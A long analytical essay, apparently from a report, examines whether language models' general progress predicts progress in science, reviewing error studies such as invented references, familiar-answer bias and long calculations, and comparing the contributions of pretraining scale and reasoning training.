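These gains are real, and they rule out the view that models improve only at mathematics and code. But both tests reduce judgement to a number. In the taste test, somebody else set the goal and a computer can measure the result, so the task looks more like the metal-compound project than like choosing what to study. Todd acknowledges that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other abilities, though probably still fast.

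Kapoor and colleagues and Todd agree that the gap exists but disagree about its direction. Settling this would require giving the same open-ended tasks to successive generations of models. Epoch's two rounds are an early attempt, in which a higher general score came with a large gain in research work for one company's model and none for the other's. Between October and November, Anthropic's best Fable model rose from 166 to 174 on the general index and from 65 to 82 percent on Epoch's tasks. OpenAI's Astra rose from 169 to about the same level as Fable on the index but stayed at 65 percent on the tasks. The rounds were less than a month apart and included only a handful of tasks, so they can't establish a trend.

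## Studies of errors: the same failures in general language and in science?

We can learn more from the kinds of mistakes a model makes than from its score alone. If the same ability underlies both ordinary language tasks and scientific ones, a model that is weak in it should make the same kinds of mistakes in both, such as inventing a source or losing track partway through a long calculation. As the ability improves, those mistakes should become rarer in both at about the same time. Progress on general text would then be a fair guide to progress in science, as the transfer assumption requires.

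Many studies have found the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. It is much harder to find evidence that the mistakes shrink together.

### Invented references

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Training data contains millions of citations, so a language model learns their form very well, but any particular citation may appear only a few times. If the model can't recall a real citation, it can still make up a plausible one.

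Models have the same weakness with scientific references, and *HiSciBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often those references are wrong. Models wrote literature reviews on 60 topics, such as machine learning for fluid dynamics. Another language model rated each review for coverage, structure, relevance, synthesis and critical analysis. The researchers separately checked whether the cited works existed and whether details such as authors and year were right.

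| System | Content rating (out of 5) | References verified | References with correct details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.99 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.65 | 19% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.44 | 18% | 2% |
| S1-Literature, a model for scientific literature | 4.82 | 22% | 12% |
| SurveyX, a system for writing reviews | 4.61 | 71% | 46% |

GPT-5's reviews were nearly perfect according to the judge, but of the 35 references in an average review, only about seven could be verified.

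This failure does not seem to shrink as a model gets better at science. On the benchmark's data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 14 percent, yet GPT-5 was hardly better at citing real papers. SurveyX was far better at this than either, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, or looking papers up instead of recalling them. So the best remedy in this comparison has little to do with scaling. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may invent fewer references, but a newer model that searches the web would improve for the same reason as SurveyX. *HiSciBench* has no matching test on non-scientific topics, so we can't compare how often models invent references in the two settings.

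### Familiar answers

Models tend to write what is common in text even when it is wrong, and invented references are one example. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this tendency in *Embers of Autoregression*, based on how models learn. A system trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13 places. When the shift was 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The two tasks are equally hard, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 also did better when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, decoding 51 percent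 of those messages and 13 percent of unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 percent.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), repeated some of the tests with o1. The effect of rare *tasks* almost vanished, at least on easy material. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 percent of the time, against 100 percent for the usual first letters. The effect of unlikely *answers* remained. On the cipher, o1 scored 92 percent for the most likely messages and 47 percent for the least likely. Both scores had risen a lot, but the gap between them had grown from 38 to 45 points. So even two closely related failures, tested by the same team on the same models, did not shrink together.

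In physics, the familiar answer is often a standard law. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) invented worlds with different laws to test whether models could set the standard ones aside. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so objects fall at a constant speed. A stone that falls 5 meters in the first second has fallen 10 meters after two seconds, compared with about 20 in our world. The models received twelve observations in everyday language and had to work out the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases.

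Three models made five attempts each, and 6 of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to ordinary physics in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time and failed three times only because its set of rules was badly organized. None of the 15 attempts passed in a harder world, where every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value per second. In that world, the models almost always got the direction of a change right but often calculated its size with standard formulas. This looks a lot like the cipher failure, but the experiment was very small and run by one researcher, and language models did most of the marking.

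Similar mistakes turn up in ordinary physics problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists go through six physics benchmarks. In all four attempts at a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6-Sol used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded. In another problem, it applied a textbook argument about the center of mass to the landing points of an exploded projectile. The argument holds for the fragments' positions at a single moment, but they could land at different times.

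The same audit gives reason for caution about error studies in general, because a list of "failures in physics" compiled from the original marks would have consisted mostly of faults in the benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors that the physicists traced to a source, only 19 were the model's. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or graders that rejected correct answers. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 percent after Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading.

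### Changed names and numbers

If a model relies on familiar text, small changes to a familiar problem should make it less accurate. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it correctly answered 622.4. When they changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, varied school word problems in a similar way. According to Zhang, adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy by more than 60 percentage points in the worst case. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) used 25 famous logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. Eleven leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did clearly worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the old solution. For example, if the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across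 a river were changed so that the boat had room for all three, one trip would be enough, but a model repeating the old solution would still describe seven.

Scientific tests have begun to guard against this. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), which asks models to find the equation behind a set of data, rewrites 100 well-known physics equations in unusual forms so that a model can't simply recognize them. *SciEval* made an earlier attempt with freshly generated physics questions, though GPT-4's lower score on them is hard to interpret.

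The newest evidence from general tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four, and the versions within a family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but when a model had to get all four versions right in four runs each, the average for those five fell to 86 percent.

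Most of these failures were slips on a particular version, and a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail another. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent of the families, compared with the 77 percent expected if its results on the four versions were unrelated. A missing skill would have produced a much larger difference. The old weakness still exists but accounts for only 8 percent of wrong answers, in which a model answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise. The exam's error rates don't describe everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

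### Long calculations

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, studied why models fail on problems with many dependent steps. It tested them on multiplication, a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house, and an optimization problem that requires solving smaller versions of itself first.

A model can seem nearly right at multiplication without having the method. In 47 × 38 = 1,786, the final 6 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so a model can learn to get last digits right from a simple pattern, but the middle digits depend on several partial products and on carrying correctly between them. *Faith and Fate* looks for such simple patterns in the answers of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and proves that errors accumulate as steps are added, whether in sequence or in parallel. The pᵏ calculation for answers with k steps is a simple case of this.

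The proof applies to any subject, so we should expect the same breakdown in science, and the invalid molecules in the synthesis routes studied by Song and colleagues are a plausible example. Ansari and colleagues found a different breakdown, at the end of a solution. One particle-physics question asked for the sum of three quantities. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals and reported about 0.09 instead of 192.

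*Humanity's First Exam* contains a close parallel. Models made errors in carrying out a simple text procedure in 132 cases, and in 42 of these the model had worked out the right answer but then wrote a different one. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 cases. The strongest models have almost stopped making this mistake on easy tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98 percent of the families in mathematics and symbol manipulation. GPT-5.6-Sol still made it on an advanced physics problem, but that problem was so much harder than the easy tasks that the contrast doesn't show slower progress in science.

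### Answering without enough evidence

A scientist often has to say that the evidence does not settle a question. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that could decline to answer, and tested it on scientific claims (the SciFact dataset) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). A language model first splits each claim into conditions that must hold. A separate program, the verifier, then estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's confidence is:

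confidence = the largest value of |support − contradiction| among the essential conditions

The system answers only if this number is above a threshold. The table gives the share of wrong answers for three of the six language models, when the system answered every question and when it answered only the 80 percent it was most confident about.

| Model | SciFact, all | SciFact, 80% | PubMedQA, all | PubMedQA, 80% |
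|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 61% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 51% | 65% | 66% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that declining to answer matters more than the choice of model. Declining a fifth of the questions helped on SciFact, but on PubMedQA it slightly raised the error rate for all six models. Errors there fell only when the system declined many more questions.

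The formula may explain why. Suppose the system checks an invented claim that a vitamin shortens colds in children. The evidence clearly shows that the study was of children (support 0.95, contradiction 0.02) but is vague about whether their colds were shorter (support 0.30, contradiction 0.25). The differences between support and contradiction are 0.93 and 0.05, and the system uses the larger one. On PubMedQA, one supported condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others, so the system would answer "yes" with high confidence even though it is unclear whether the colds were shorter.

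The study also shows little about the models themselves. All six used the same verifier, which probably accounts for their nearly identical results on SciFact. It is also hard to believe that Flan-T5-large, a small model from 2022, is better than GPT-5.2 at biomedical questions. Zhang found a more direct sign of overconfidence by having models review their own work in the invented physical worlds. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model reported none.

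Models also seldom decline to answer general questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they avoided committing to an answer in only 4 percent of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39 percent of their wrong answers, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. But all of these questions had answers, and Kelly and colleagues did not count how often models expressed doubt when they were right. Overconfidence appears in both settings, but these studies measure it too differently to compare its size.

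### Misreading pictures

About 73 percent of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from errors of visual perception, which have little to do with language. Most were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. For example, one question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. These errors are common partly because 58 percent of the questions include a picture. But each of the top nine models also did worse on questions with pictures. They passed 83 to 97 percent of the text-only families and 64 to 89 percent of those with pictures.

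Two other benchmarks from late 2026 had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to missing something the picture only implied, and 5 percent to abstract reasoning.

A model that miscounts mugs may also miscount the peaks in a spectrum, as GPT-4o's poor perception score on *Scientists' First Exam* suggested. This is probably the best example of a failure shared by everyday and scientific tasks. But it gives the transfer assumption little support, because the scaling laws for web text don't cover images.

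More reasoning effort also helped less with visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of families it passed rose from 55 to 97.5 percent in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. For this model, the rate of improvement in one area would not have helped predict the rate in the other.

### Failures that belong to science

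Some scientific mistakes have no clear counterpart in general language. In one *HiSciBench* task, models had to use 240 years of surface temperatures to map how often each place had a five-year spell above 280 K (about 7 °C). In one failed attempt, the model's program ran without errors but required every latitude to be above 280 K at the same time, which never happens, so the map showed zero everywhere. The bug is an ordinary programming mistake, but noticing it takes some knowledge of the world, because the tropics are always warmer than 280 K and a map of zeros can't be right.

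Weighing measurements is another example. Suppose one laboratory measures a quantity as 4.1 ± 0.1 and another as 4.6 ± 0.5. The standard method gives the first result 25 times the weight of the second, for a combined value of about 4.12, where a plain average would give 4.35. A model can learn the formula from statistics textbooks. It is harder to judge whether to believe the ± 0.1, which depends on how the laboratory works and what it may have overlooked. Ordinary web text gives a model little practice at this, and none of these benchmarks tests it directly. GPT-5's trouble with NMR spectra shows that a strong general model can still do badly at a specialized skill.

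These scientific failures count against the argument from shared failures, because a model could stop making every mistake known from general language and still make them. If they delay a research project, better general scores will not speed it up. The distinction between scientific and general failures isn't sharp, though, because reading a spectrum includes counting peaks, and people also weigh unreliable witnesses in everyday life.

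### What follows from a shared failure

| Failure | General tasks | Science | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Court cases invented by ChatGPT | 17 to 22% of references verified for most systems | Retrieval helps most; no recent comparison of the two settings |
| Familiar answers | Cipher: 51% against 13% for GPT-4 | Return to standard laws in invented worlds | Reduced in text, still present in physics |
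| Changed names and numbers | Old solutions to altered puzzles | Suspected, with few clean tests | A small part of errors on easy questions |
| Long calculations | Multiplication and logic puzzles | Right steps, wrong final quantity | Rare on easy tasks for the best models |
| Answering without evidence | 4% of wrong answers decline to commit | Self-reviews miss most errors | Present in both, without a common measure |
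| Misread pictures | 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* | Miscounted peaks and other perception errors | The main weakness on easy questions |
| Noisy data and spectra | No clear counterpart | Low score on NMR spectra | Largely untested |

Most of the failures appear in both settings, as the argument predicts, but a single underlying ability is only one possible reason. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can have the same gaps even if their abilities in language and science are separate. In one question family in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while hardly any failed the other three. The errors that Song and colleagues found across providers in chemistry and physics also fit this explanation.

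The training method may also explain why the same failures appear in general language and in science. Next-token prediction favors likely text in every subject, and McCoy and colleagues predicted their results from this alone. But a shared cause of errors doesn't imply that avoiding them takes the same skills in both areas.

Even if two failures have the same cause, their rates can fall at very different speeds. Suppose a model fails 40 percent of the time on both a language task and a scientific one, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the language error rate but cuts the scientific one by only a tenth. After three such increases, the model fails 5 percent of the time on language and 29 percent on science. A forecast that assumed both rates would fall together because the failures were shared would have predicted 5 percent on both.

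Such a difference seems to exist even between neighboring sciences. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made much less progress on the physics problems and fully solved none, although the same family of models answers well-posed physics questions almost as reliably as mathematical ones.

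A better test of the argument would follow a single model through pretraining. Researchers could check at regular intervals how often it invents references in a history essay and in a chemistry review, or how often changing a number causes it to get a shopping problem or a physics problem wrong. If the general and scientific error rates fell together, and continued to do so after the share of scientific text changed, that would be evidence for one underlying ability. The studies here compare finished models, so they can't separate that explanation from the others.

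## Models with and without reasoning training

GPT-4 answered 39 percent of the expert-level questions in GPQA correctly, and the best models now answer more than 90 percent. Since GPT-4, developers have made at least two big changes. They pretrained larger models on more text, which the original scaling laws describe, and from 2024 they added reasoning training, which those laws don't cover. Some models had far more of one than the other, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each improved performance on science questions.

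### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after announcing o1. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than GPT-4o and no reasoning training. OpenAI did not publish its size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the increase in pretraining at about tenfold in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). With the original Hoffmann constants, ten times the computation would cut the reducible loss by about 30 percent.

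The scores in the table are OpenAI's own. Those for AIME (the high-school mathematics exam) come from its launch posts, and the rest come from its *simple-evals*. SimpleQA consists of short, difficult factual questions. o3-mini is a small reasoning model, shown here at its highest effort setting.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.1% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
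| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 74.4% | 87.3% |
| MMLU | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| SimpleQA | 40.1% | 62.5% | 42.6% | 13.8% |

GPT-4.5 gained 16 points over GPT-4o on GPQA, nearly three-quarters of o1's gain. In mathematics, it gained 27 points and o1 gained 65, but on SimpleQA it gained 22 and o1 gained less than 3. At first sight, pretraining was still improving scientific answers in 2025, and reasoning training mattered most in mathematics.

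The 16-point figure depends heavily on which version of GPT-4o is used for comparison, though. The table uses the August 2024 version. The November 2024 version scored only 46.0 percent on GPQA, which is 23.5 points below GPT-4.5 and 29.7 below o1.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from scale. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's performance to changes in architecture and training methods as well as more computation and data, and it trained the model partly on data derived from smaller models. Two months after GPT-4.5, it released GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that also answers without reasoning at length. It scored 65.0 percent on GPQA, within 5 points of GPT-4.5, but only 16.8 percent on SimpleQA. A developer could evidently get most of GPT-4.5's improvement in science without a very large model. Better-chosen training text is a likely explanation, since a small model can learn from selected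 technical material what only a much larger model would learn from a plain web crawl.

Reasoning training does not seem to make up for a small model's size on questions about obscure facts. GPT-4.5 scored far above both small models on SimpleQA, which fits the finding by Roberts and colleagues that larger models do better on factual questions. But o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on GPQA despite answering very few SimpleQA questions correctly, so GPQA must depend more on reasoning than on recalling obscure facts.

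Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 still scored 86 percent on GPQA Diamond in the tests by Song and colleagues. A forecast based only on pretraining computation would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

### Physics gained more than biology

OpenAI also published o1's GPQA Diamond results for each science. It did not give the number of questions in each, but the majority-vote scores in the same table are possible only with counts of 86, 93 and 19, which add up to the full 198. The last column is calculated from the scores.

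| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 8.8 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 2.7 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 1.4 |

The improvement in biology is about one and a half questions, so it could be chance. The order of the subjects is what we would expect if reasoning training helps most with long calculations, but this test is too small to do more than suggest that. Fewer than one in ten GPQA questions are about biology, so a gain on GPQA as a whole is mostly a gain in physics and chemistry.

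Human Progress quotes Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, who said that chatbots hardly became more useful for scientific tasks in the year and a half after GPT-4, but that this changed with the o1 models. Exam scores were improving before White saw much practical benefit. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's GPQA scores rose from 42.5 percent for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 53.1 percent for GPT-4o.

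o1 spends much longer on each answer than GPT-4o, and extra time might have explained its lead. Epoch AI tested this by letting GPT-4o produce up to a million tokens per question. As The Decoder reports, GPT-4o still did not come close to o1-preview, the early version of o1, on GPQA. Epoch estimated that even $1,000 worth of output would leave it more than 10 points behind. The training had changed what the model could do with the time.

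### Why the answers have to be checkable

In reasoning training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one, and an algorithm makes the successful ways of working more likely. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, published a fully worked example. Their models made 16 attempts at each problem and received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its standard form, the algorithm they used then gives each attempt a weight:

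weight = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the others less probable. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would get a useful signal from only about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts. Reasoning training of this kind therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems occasionally.

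Reasoning training also requires checking a very large number of answers. In each training step used by Cheng and colleagues, the checker had to mark 8,192 attempts at 512 problems before the next step could begin. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran the model's program on test cases. Science was harder to check because the answers were often open-ended, so they used another language model to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference. They considered this checker and the science questions noisy, and therefore filtered the questions strictly. They kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, compared with 54,000 of about 162,000 in mathematics.

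Those questions had known answers. If each attempt were instead a new molecule, a laboratory would have to make and test 8,192 compounds for each training step. Reasoning training can therefore speed up mathematics and code far more easily than experimental science.

A simulator can replace laboratory experiments when the physical laws are well known. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes training a model on problems whose answers came from MuJoCo, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Scores on a separate physics benchmark rose by 2.8 points on problems at or below high-school level and by 5.6 points on postgraduate problems. The model also improved on problems the simulator did not cover. But mechanics is an unusually favorable case. No simulator of a human cell is accurate enough to show whether a drug will work.

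### Does training on mathematics help in science?

Even if developers can train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, other sciences may benefit. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six areas. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other areas. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting what a program does and reading tables rose much less unless the model had trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base models had seen far more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so training in almost any area could improve their use of that material.

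Other experiments support this, with some differences between subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter base model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test after training in any of four areas. Its GPQA score also benefited from training outside science, but less readily. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) used only logic puzzles in the later training of a 7-billion-parameter model. That model solved 36 percent of hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 tries, compared with 16 percent for the baseline model.

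Training on code transfers less reliably. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles and vice versa, whereas training on code helped a model that already followed instructions but could hinder a base model. Transfer also depends on the training method. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than training the model to imitate worked solutions.

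Cheng and colleagues also compared finished models from three teams that started from the same family of base models but used different reasoning training. The table gives the models' scores on GPQA Diamond.

| Reasoning training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Guru (six areas, including science) | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (mainly mathematics) | 37.6% | 55.7% |
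| SimpleRL (mainly mathematics) | 36.0% | 46.5% |

The model with the best score was trained mainly on mathematics, so a model does not need science problems during reasoning training to do well on GPQA. But larger base models raised scores by 10 to 18 points, while the choice of reasoning training changed them by 5 points among the small models and 9 among the large ones. Pretraining therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of reasoning training. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much reasoning training added in total. DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1, which also share a base model, show that the gain can be large on research questions.

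Even within mathematics and code, transfer from other subjects was much weaker on the harder tests than on the easy ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than after training on a mixture, but 9.2 points lower on simple programming problems.

### Drawing out old abilities or adding new ones

If reasoning training only draws out what a model learned from text, the scaling law for text still sets the limit on what the model can do. Researchers test this by giving the base model many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is:

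pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 48 percent chance of at least one success in 32 tries. Reasoning training that raised the success rate from 2 to 60 percent would make the model far more useful without necessarily giving it a new ability. If it added no new ability, the trained model should do better when each model gets one try, and the base model should catch up when both get many.

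Cheng and colleagues saw this on AIME with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the base model caught up at 64 tries, but the 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining text, reasoning training let models of both sizes solve problems that the base models did not. The result also changed with settings that control how varied a model's attempts are, so pass@k does not cleanly measure a model's ability. The same caution applies to the result for training on puzzles, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will usually fail it in all 32 tries.

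More direct evidence that pretraining matters comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of how easily people can follow a model's reasoning. Models built on a base model with lower loss were better at reasoning *without* writing out any working. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Pretraining thus improves reasoning itself as well as the stock of facts a model can reason about. The study does not establish that the same loss limits what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning for an hour.

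Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a stronger position in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and he published the losses of OpenAI's models to support this. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raschka (2026) makes clear in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures are for computer code, so they cannot show how loss on web pages or scientific papers changed. The model with a loss of 0.76 may also have had much more reasoning training than its predecessors, in which case these figures cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of lower loss.

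In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to separate the gains that accompany better text prediction from other gains in reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimated how fast scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability, rose over time among models whose base models predicted text equally well. They rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was nearly the same whether he measured prediction error (loss) on code, web text or a mixture. On this estimate, about half of the recent progress would have happened without any improvement in text prediction. The other half accompanied better prediction but was not necessarily caused by it.

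The 52 percent figure is the best available estimate of the division, but it isn't specific to science because the index mixes many kinds of test. It also includes every improvement made outside pretraining, such as longer answers. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The share is probably higher in mathematics, where reasoning training works best, and lower in subjects with few checkable problems.

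### A costlier kind of scaling

Ord doubts that reasoning training can replace pretraining as a source of broad progress, partly because a model can learn much less from each token. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 bits late in training, when the model can already predict much of the text. In reasoning training, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than the 3 bits late in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is millions of times less.

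A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5 percent success rate, it provides about 0.3 bits. Partial credit can provide more. Ord acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others, since knowing that a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on how much the model can learn per token, but does not measure how useful that learning is.

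OpenAI's results also show how much computation these gains require. Its charts for o1 have no numbers on the computation axes, but they appear to cover about a factor of 100. Over that range, more reasoning training raised the AIME score from roughly 33 to 66 percent, and more computation when answering raised it from roughly 20 to 80 percent. For o3, OpenAI increased computation for both training and answering by about another factor of ten, and the GPQA score rose from 75.7 percent for o1 to 82.8 percent for o3.

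Those early increases added little to the total compute used for training because reasoning training started so small. Suppose it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 percent. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and the one after that makes it more than five times larger. A steep rise in scores during the early increases is therefore a poor basis for forecasting later gains.

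Ord also claims that reasoning training produces narrower progress than pretraining. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, so in the GPT-4 era, models that scored higher in one subject usually did better in others. But developers have to choose the problems for reasoning training. The transfer experiments support a moderate version of this claim. Training on mathematics helps with physics and chemistry questions, but the benefit shrinks on harder tests, and performance on other tasks can get worse.

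Later evidence fits his description of pretraining less well. In October 2025 he saw little progress in scaling pretraining since GPT-4. Around the same time, Transformer described a pause that would end once companies had built larger data centers and used up the cheap gains from reasoning. OpenAI's figures show losses falling steeply in 2026, which supports the idea of a pause and means that reasoning training has not simply replaced pretraining.

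Some of the disagreement comes from the word "scaling", which people now use for larger models, more text, better text, more reinforcement learning and longer answers. All of these can improve a model, but the original laws cover only larger models and more text of the same kind. No public law for reinforcement learning is as well established. A claim in 2026 that scaling works for science may therefore be true without being evidence that the original laws carry over to scientific reasoning.

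### Extrapolating from GPT-4

OpenAI's losses allow a rough estimate of what a forecaster in 2023 would have concluded from pretraining alone. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss on code fell by 0.08, and the odds of a correct answer on the three science tests compared earlier rose by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by another 0.15. If the odds had kept rising by the same factor per unit of loss, they would have grown 5 to 17 times, and GPT-4's score of 39 percent on GPQA would have risen to between 75 and 91 percent.

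The calculated score is not far below the 95 percent of the best models, and it would have been a good forecast for 2023. But the timing would have been wrong, because OpenAI's losses fell most steeply in 2026 and o1 had already passed 75 percent in September 2024. The calculation takes its slope from a single pair of models and relies on loss on code, so the agreement on the final score may be luck. The timing error is harder to dismiss, because o1 had reasoning training and the GPT-4-era data could not have shown its effect.

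An extrapolation from GPT-4-era models therefore works best as an estimate of what better pretraining would do by itself. It will usually underestimate progress on problems with checkable answers. The faster trend since o1 may not hold for every science, because it comes largely from mathematics, code and questions with known answers, and physics gained far more from o1 than biology did. For work that depends on slow experiments, the older, slower trend may still be the better starting point until someone measures how much reasoning training helps there.
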